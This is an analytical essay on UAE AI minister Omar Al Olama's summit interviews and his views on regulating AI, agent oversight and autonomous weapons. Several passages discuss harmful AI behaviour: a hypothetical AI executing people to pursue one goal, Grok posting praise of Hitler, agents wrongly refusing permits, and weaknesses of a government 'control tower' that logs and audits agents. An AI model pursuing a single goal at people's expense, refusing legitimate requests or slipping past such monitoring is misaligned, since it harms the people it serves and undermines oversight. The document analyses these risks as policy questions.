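Elon Musk, whom Al Gergawi had interviewed in 2017, appeared by video on 13 February 2025. By then he owned xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and was leading President Trump's campaign to shrink the US government. The conversation covered that campaign, AI and tunnels.

The fullest account of Musk's views on AI is a paraphrase in the Sri Lankan magazine Business Today. He said that AI safety depends on making AI "maximally truth-seeking". He cited Google's Gemini, which had produced pictures of America's founding fathers as an ethnically diverse group. He reasoned that if developers train a model to put some aim above accuracy, a much more powerful model might pursue the same aim by terrible means. According to CBS News' *Musk calls for U.S. to "delete entire agencies" at home* (2025), he imagined an AI built for "diversity at all costs" deciding that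 too many men held power and executing them.

The example is lurid, but many safety researchers share the underlying worry about a powerful system that pursues one goal and ignores everything else. Truth-seeking doesn't remove that worry, because a system can predict exactly how its actions will affect people and give those effects no weight. "Maximal" truth-seeking is also itself a single goal. Musk hoped that a well-raised AI would be curious and help humanity grow. Curiosity is weak protection, though, because a curious system might experiment on people as scientists do on laboratory mice.

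Musk also cited truth-seeking as what set Grok apart from its rivals. Business Recorder reported that he had made the same case at an investor forum in Riyadh the previous October. In Dubai he called the coming Grok 3 "scary smart" and attacked OpenAI, which he was trying to buy for $97.4 billion. Despite this stated aim of truth-seeking, Grok posted praise of Hitler on X in July 2025, and xAI apologised.

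During the interview, Al Olama announced that the UAE would work with Musk on the Dubai Loop, an underground transport system, according to Arab News' *UAE announces Dubai Loop project in collaboration with Elon Musk* (2025). Musk's tunnelling firm would build it. Musk had already signed a draft agreement with the government, and the contract could cost billions, according to The Circuit's *Musk talks digging tunnels and cutting budgets at Dubai summit*. Al Olama asked about criticisms of the tunnels' safety, but he was in a poor position to press Musk while announcing a deal with him. Musk brushed the criticisms aside by comparing a tunnel to a submarine beneath a storm.

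Still, having such people answer a minister in public has some value. A journalist would probably have asked Altman about G42, but couldn't have accepted his conference proposal on the spot. Al Olama asked good questions about poor countries and about what a regulator should do first, and the answers are on record for others to quote back. He was weaker at following up. When Huang failed to name a use of AI to regulate, Al Olama moved on to the future of GPUs.

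### Joseph Tsai and Chamath Palihapitiya, 2026

On 4 February 2026 Al Olama moderated "Where Is AI Heading?", a session with Joseph Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and Chamath Palihapitiya, who runs the investment firm Social Capital. They discussed sovereign AI, as Huang had two years earlier, and recommended a less expensive approach than his.

Palihapitiya predicted that within three to five years every country would have to decide how much control it wanted over its own productivity. Both guests recommended open-source models. Dayanand (2026) reports in *WGS 2026* that Tsai thought a government could download a model, run it on its own infrastructure and train it further without the original developer's involvement. The government could then "claim sovereignty and ownership of the model".

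A government with its own copy of an open model doesn't have to send its data abroad, and no foreign company can switch the copy off. This is a better argument for open models than transparency, which Palihapitiya offered, as the 2024 delegates had. The government still depends on developers to publish the next version, and it may not be able to tell what the training has put into the current one.

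Tsai had a commercial interest too. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and earns money when people train and run models on its cloud, as Alibaba Group's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. A government that followed his advice exactly, on its own machines, would pay Alibaba nothing for the cloud, but it would add to Qwen's users.

Tsai also contradicted Huang on cost. *AI hype could cost billions with no return, warns top investor* (Al Qaydi, 2026) reports that Tsai compared building every layer of AI to building a military industry and said it was "not for everybody". Huang had been talking about data centres and a national language model, not every layer, but a leader would still draw up very different budgets from the two men's advice.

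The discussion of whether AI was a bubble produced opposite headlines. Al Qaydi's article warned of billions spent for no return, while Khan (2026), in *There is no AI bubble, Alibaba Group chairman says*, led with Tsai's reassurance. Tsai said that the largest companies had roughly doubled their yearly capital spending, from $60–80 billion each to $120–150 billion. He saw no bubble, because they were investing for expected demand and still believed that more computing would produce better models. But investors in a bubble also expect future demand, and it may not arrive. Tsai admitted that there was no clear return yet and said he would hate to be the finance chief who had to explain this to investors. Because Alibaba was itself spending heavily, his admission is more credible than his reassurance.

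Palihapitiya compared the spending to earlier infrastructure booms that left lasting assets even when early returns were unclear. That is less reassuring for a country that pays for the assets, as the UAE does, than for one that uses them later. He added that AI might discover a better battery or superconductor, which would make today's energy investments worth much less.

Asked about countries that had yet to deploy AI, he advised them to pick a model, use it for schools, health care and basic services, and stay "one generation behind" the frontier. He dismissed AI agents as the industry's latest word for justifying another $200–300 billion of investment. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and in April the UAE took the opposite view with its plan to move half of government to them.

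### Data centres after the strikes of March 2026

On 1 March, less than four weeks after the session, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE during the war between Iran and the US and Israel, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted banking and other digital services, according to WiredGov's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* (2026). The advice to build at home doesn't address this danger, which neither Huang nor the 2026 guests seem to have discussed on stage. Amazon is an American company, but Emirati ownership wouldn't have protected the buildings.

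By September the UAE was revising, but not abandoning, its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI data-centre project, one of the largest outside the United States. Six people told Reuters that the war had prompted officials to rethink how and where to build critical infrastructure (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that commentators were wrong to declare the Gulf's AI ambitions over. The analyst Sebastian Sons told DW that the UAE had invested too much to turn around. He may well be right about what the government will do, but money already spent doesn't make the next data centre a good investment.

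The strikes are a bigger problem for Huang's version of sovereign AI than for Tsai's. A government can keep copies of an open model in several countries and restart it wherever it can get chips, but it can't move a data centre out of range. The copies abroad would be subject to another country's laws, which is the kind of dependence Huang had told governments to avoid.

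## What he says about regulating AI

Al Olama mostly asks the questions on the summit's stage, so his own views on regulation come out in passing. His clearest statement there was to Euronews. Gregory (2026), in *What happened on day one of World Governments Summit in Dubai?*, paraphrases him as saying that governments must match AI adoption with institutional readiness, skills development and regulatory clarity. The list is sensible, but it doesn't cover what a government should do if adoption gets ahead of the rest. The UAE may face that situation itself, because two months later it set a two-year deadline for moving half of government to AI agents.

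His fuller statements come from elsewhere, mainly Davos in January 2024 and a run of speeches and interviews between July and October 2026.

### Understanding AI before regulating it

Al Olama told a panel in Davos on 16 January 2024 that there was "a lot of ignorance when it comes to the technology, especially in government". He said officials who don't understand AI want to put tape around it and ban it. The World Economic Forum published the transcript. GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister* reports that he made the same complaint that week in a discussion produced with Microsoft.

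His remedy is training. By then more than 400 Emirati officials had taken a course on AI and its ethics, run by the government with the University of Oxford. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) reports that nine technology companies support the newer and far bigger programme for 80,000 employees. That programme should spread skills, but officials who learn about AI from the companies that sell it may not learn to ask them hard questions.

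He gave self-driving cars as an example of premature alarm. He recalled people saying in 2017 that the cars would crash and kill people, so governments had to regulate them at once. "Did we regulate self-driving cars?" he asked. "Not yet." He concluded that governments jump into the hype and then lose interest.

He is probably right about the loss of interest, but the example is wrong. Dubai itself had issued a law on autonomous vehicles in April 2023, nine months before he spoke. California had required permits for years, and in October 2023 its regulators suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The regulators needed the legal power to take the cars off the road, but they didn't need to understand the software in any depth.

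"Understand first" also has a timing problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can steer it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries depend on it and it is hard to change. Al Olama's advice addresses only the early ignorance, and assumes that officials can catch up. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel warned that AI was advancing faster than researchers could fully understand it, according to MITSMR Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*. If the panel is right, a government that waits until it understands AI could wait indefinitely. It would do better to start with rules that don't depend on knowing how a model works, such as a duty to report accidents.

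### The printing press

Al Olama uses the history of the printing press to argue against banning AI. At the Fortune Global Forum in Abu Dhabi in November 2023, he said the Middle East banned the press for 200 years and fell behind. By his account, calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared corrupted copies of the Quran, and the sultan's advisers didn't know what the machine would do. He said people now give much the same reasons for restricting AI. Later, at Davos, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, mentioned the press as one possible comparison for AI, and he said only that AI has elements of every such technology.

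Writers have long repeated the story that Ottoman sultans outlawed printing in 1485 and 1515, but the historian Kathryn Schwartz found little evidence for it. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul in the 1490s. The state licensed a Muslim printer, Ibrahim Müteferrika, in 1727, but he published fewer than 20 titles in his lifetime. Something besides a ban was holding printing back, perhaps weak demand in a society with a large and respected manuscript trade.

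Even if the ban was real, it would only be an argument against bans, and most proposals for regulating AI aren't bans. The European countries that gained most from printing also regulated it. England licensed printers for much of the 16th and 17th centuries and passed a copyright law in 1710. Much of this regulation was censorship and not a model to follow, but it shows that a country can regulate a technology and still benefit from it.

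The comparison has an awkward side for an Emirati minister. The printing press changed Europe partly because people used it to print what their rulers didn't want read, and the UAE tightly controls speech. A government that took this lesson seriously would have to worry about its rules on what people may say with AI at least as much as its rules on developers.

### International oversight

"I don't think a single country can get it right," Al Olama said at Davos, because the harm crosses borders. He compared AI to climate change and, in the discussion with GZERO Media, to pandemics. On the panel he called the chance of AI taking over the world very low at present, but also said it was "only a matter of time before we have a catastrophe". He seems to have meant more ordinary cross-border harm, which would make the two remarks compatible.

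The climate comparison is less encouraging than he made it sound. Governments have agreed for more than 30 years that climate change needs a common response, yet global emissions have risen for most of that time.

He went further on 6 July 2026, speaking for the UAE's president at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He warned that AI could become "tyrannical" by reinforcing the power of those who already have it, and said that technology must be accessible to "the many … not just the few". In *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*, Combs (2026) reported him as saying that access to technology and infrastructure had to come first. According to MITSMR Middle East, he also called for stronger international institutions and independent judicial mechanisms to oversee AI across borders.

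The state news agency's account of the speech, which Al Bayan carried, leaves out his remarks about tyranny and judges. Its main point is that governments should move from regulating the technology to governing its impact and results, and from focusing on models to focusing on whole systems that connect governments, industries and communities. The two versions may quote different parts of one speech, but readers of the Arabic account would have missed his most demanding request.

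It is also the vaguest. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its authority, so nobody could sue an AI company there. A court that could hear such a case would need a new treaty, which would matter little unless the countries where the largest AI companies are based signed it.

Al Olama's support for stronger institutions seems to be the closest he has come to endorsing an IAEA-style body. When Altman proposed one in 2024, Al Olama promised to host a conference about it, which isn't the same as supporting it. His emphasis on results even points away from such a body, because it would act before deployment, whereas a government that regulates impact has to wait until there is an impact. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, had argued on the Davos panel for regulating risky uses rather than the technology, and the delegates to the 2024 roundtable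 agreed with him a month later.

The point about access is stronger, and the UAE has an interest on both sides of it. It depends on American chips, so it is right to fear that a few countries could cut others off. But its own data-centre plans put it closer to those few countries than to the ones they could cut off.

### No brakes

By October Al Olama was more worried about pessimism. In a CNBC interview that Al Bayan summarised on 8 October 2026, he said the UAE would not put the brakes on AI or ask companies to stop. He called its position "cautious optimism" and said the global debate had taken a dangerous turn towards gloom. Asked about recent leaks and security breaches at AI labs, he said people greatly exaggerated what the systems could do. He accepted that there were risks but ruled out doomsday scenarios.

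He may be right about doom, but the claim that AI's abilities are exaggerated doesn't fit his government's plans. If AI agents can do much less than people think, the UAE shouldn't be handing them half of its services. If they can do that work, they can also do a lot of damage when they go wrong or when someone misuses them.

Al Olama said AI companies call themselves "labs", which makes them sound like non-profit institutions working for the public good, when they are businesses looking for revenue. He therefore thinks people should argue less about whether the technology is dangerous and more about how to hold the companies responsible. This is a welcome change of tone from a minister who has spent years interviewing these companies' chief executives on friendly terms.

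But a court deciding whether a company was careless must still ask what harm the company should have foreseen, and that depends on how dangerous the system was. Liability is also a weak deterrent against a disaster that would bankrupt the company, since the company can't lose more than it has. This is partly why governments require aircraft makers to prove that a design is safe before it carries passengers.

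Al Olama added that the UAE already has "proactive" regulations that don't restrict innovation, and that it is the only country in the world that applies such rules. The second claim is hard to believe, because the EU's AI Act came into force in 2024, and South Korea's AI law, which combines support for industry with duties for developers, took effect in January 2026.

### Trust and the "control tower"

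A week after the CNBC interview, Al Olama was in Dubai at the annual meetings of "global future leaders", which the UAE government and the World Economic Forum organise, according to Al Bayan. There he set out the principle that AI agents must earn trust, through accountability and oversight that matches the risk, before they get wider powers to make decisions, as Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Omar Al Olama* on 14 October.

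He also disclosed how the government monitors its own AI agents. A federal "control tower" records what the agents do and how they reach decisions, and AI systems and employees continuously audit the records, according to Emarat Al Youm's *عمر العلماء* (2026). The audits are meant to catch agents that stray from their assigned course. Sky News Arabia's *كيف تراقب الإمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026) called it the first time the UAE had revealed the system.

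Central logging is a good idea, and many companies that use agents don't do it well. If an agent wrongly refuses a hundred licence applications, an auditor can find the pattern in the log and trace it to one faulty instruction. The record of why an agent made a decision is less reliable than the record of what it did, because models' explanations of their own decisions are poor, as the 2024 delegates saw. AI auditors can miss the same errors as the agents they check, especially if both run on the same model. A log also shows a mistake only after the agent has made it, so irreversible decisions need a person's approval beforehand.

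The government's deadline is the harder problem, because it conflicts with the principle that AI has to earn trust. If an official's agents are making too many errors in 2028, the official will have to miss the target or abandon the principle. Al Olama could settle this by publishing the maximum error rate an agent can have before it takes over a service, along with the agents' results.

Even the target has varied somewhat. In April the government spoke of half of its "sectors and services", in Geneva Al Olama spoke of half of government operations, and in October he spoke of half of federal services. The "next two years" have also moved with each speech, though that may only be loose phrasing. Without an agreed definition, no one can say whether the UAE has met the target.

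In Geneva, Al Olama also described a legislative system that would use AI to help draft laws faster and better, which he said would be the first in the world. Faster drafting would help a government that wants to turn the results of pilot projects into law, but it would help less with scrutiny, since the Federal National Council, the UAE's nearest equivalent to a parliament, is mostly advisory. The government is also working with the World Economic Forum on global principles for strategy in the age of AI agents, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Shaping strategy in the Agentic AI era*.

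### Autonomous weapons

Al Olama drops his objection to restrictions when it comes to weapons. At the same meetings in Dubai, he said that clear controls must prevent autonomous systems from deciding to kill people or to launch weapons, including missiles and warheads. He said the major powers have to reach a consensus on this, Christou (2026) reported in *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*. According to Emarat Al Youm, he wanted states to stop discussing the issue and make dated commitments. He warned that without agreement, accidents could destroy trust in AI generally.

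This restriction is the most specific he has proposed, and it is consistent with matching oversight to risk, because few uses of AI are riskier. Taken literally, it may be too broad, because air defences also launch missiles and a crew may have only seconds to respond to a swarm of drones. After the Iranian attacks of March 2026, the UAE has obvious reasons to want defences that react faster than people can. A workable rule would probably have to distinguish systems that shoot down missiles and drones from those that attack people.

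The powers he appealed to haven't given him what he asked for. Russia and the United States were among the countries that had opposed new binding rules, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). UN talks in November ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028 but no firm promise to rein in the weapons, and Russian opposition weakened the text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

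The United States and China have reached an understanding that people should stay involved in military decisions that rely on AI. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني* (2026) reports that they announced no way of carrying it out, and asks whether it is enough for a person to press the final button. That is not enough if the person has three seconds to decide and no information except the machine's recommendation.

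The UAE's own record on autonomous weapons is mixed. In November 2023, it abstained in a UN committee vote on the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, which 164 countries supported. Its state-owned arms company, EDGE, makes drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Al Olama's call would be more credible if the UAE made a commitment about its weapons.

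### What the UAE can enforce

Al Olama says the UAE's rules are proactive and not restrictive. Two documents from 2024 come closest to a general policy, but neither is enforceable. The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence, published that July, lists 12 principles, including safety, privacy, transparency, human oversight and the avoidance of algorithmic bias. The UAE's international stance on AI policy, which followed in the autumn, commits the country's diplomats to six principles: advancement, cooperation, community, ethics, sustainability and safety. The charter sets no fines for companies that ignore it, and people harmed by biased systems can't bring claims under it.

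The binding rules are in narrower laws, most of which the government wrote for other purposes.

| Instrument | What it covers | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| AI charter (2024) | Principles for developing and using AI | No |
| International stance (2024) | Principles for foreign policy | No |
| Federal personal data law (2021) | Personal data, including some automated decisions | Yes, but not against government bodies |
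| Regulation 10 of Dubai's financial free zone (2023) | Autonomous systems that process personal data | Yes, within the zone |
| Dubai's autonomous vehicles law (2023) | Licensing and operation of the vehicles | Yes, in Dubai |
| Federal cybercrime law (2021) | Online offences, including the use of bots to spread false news | Yes, with prison terms |

The UAE has also banned children under 15 from social media, becoming the first Arab country to do so, according to MITSMR Middle East. But it appears to have no general AI law, such as one requiring developers to test powerful models before releasing them. Al Olama's new authority, which drafts AI legislation, could change this.

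The exemption in the data law matters most for his plans. A private employer that lets software reject a job applicant generally has duties to the applicant under the law, but a ministry whose agent refuses someone a permit has none. The control tower may catch a mistaken refusal, but it reports to the government, and neither the charter nor the data law gives the person who was refused a right to see its records.

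### Surveillance and speech

*AI Governance in the GCC States*, a comparison of the Gulf countries' strategies, describes their approach as "soft regulation", which relies more on national strategies and ethical principles than on binding rules. This helps in a fast-moving field because governments can revise principles quickly. It works less well where the government itself is the likely source of harm, because the government can then choose whether to follow the principles meant to restrain it.

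Surveillance is the main case. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a messaging app popular in the UAE, was an Emirati government spying tool. The Associated Press then found corporate records tying the app to G42, OpenAI's partner in Abu Dhabi. ToTok's founders denied the accusation. The UAE's telecoms regulator replied that the country's laws prohibit data breaches and unlawful interception. That may be true, but it doesn't answer an allegation about the state, which decides what is lawful and whom to prosecute.

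Speech is the other case, and the UAE regulates it strictly. Human Rights Watch has criticised the cybercrime law for threatening free expression, because its offences of spreading false news and rumours are broad enough to cover peaceful criticism of the authorities. Al Olama told CNBC that Emirati regulation keeps AI from spreading misinformation, which he presented as a strength. It could be one if independent judges decided what was false. The constitution guarantees judges' independence, but in 2015 Gabriela Knaul, then the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, reported that the judiciary remained under the de facto control of the executive. The UAE would also benefit from the "independent judicial mechanisms" that Al Olama asked the UN for in Geneva.
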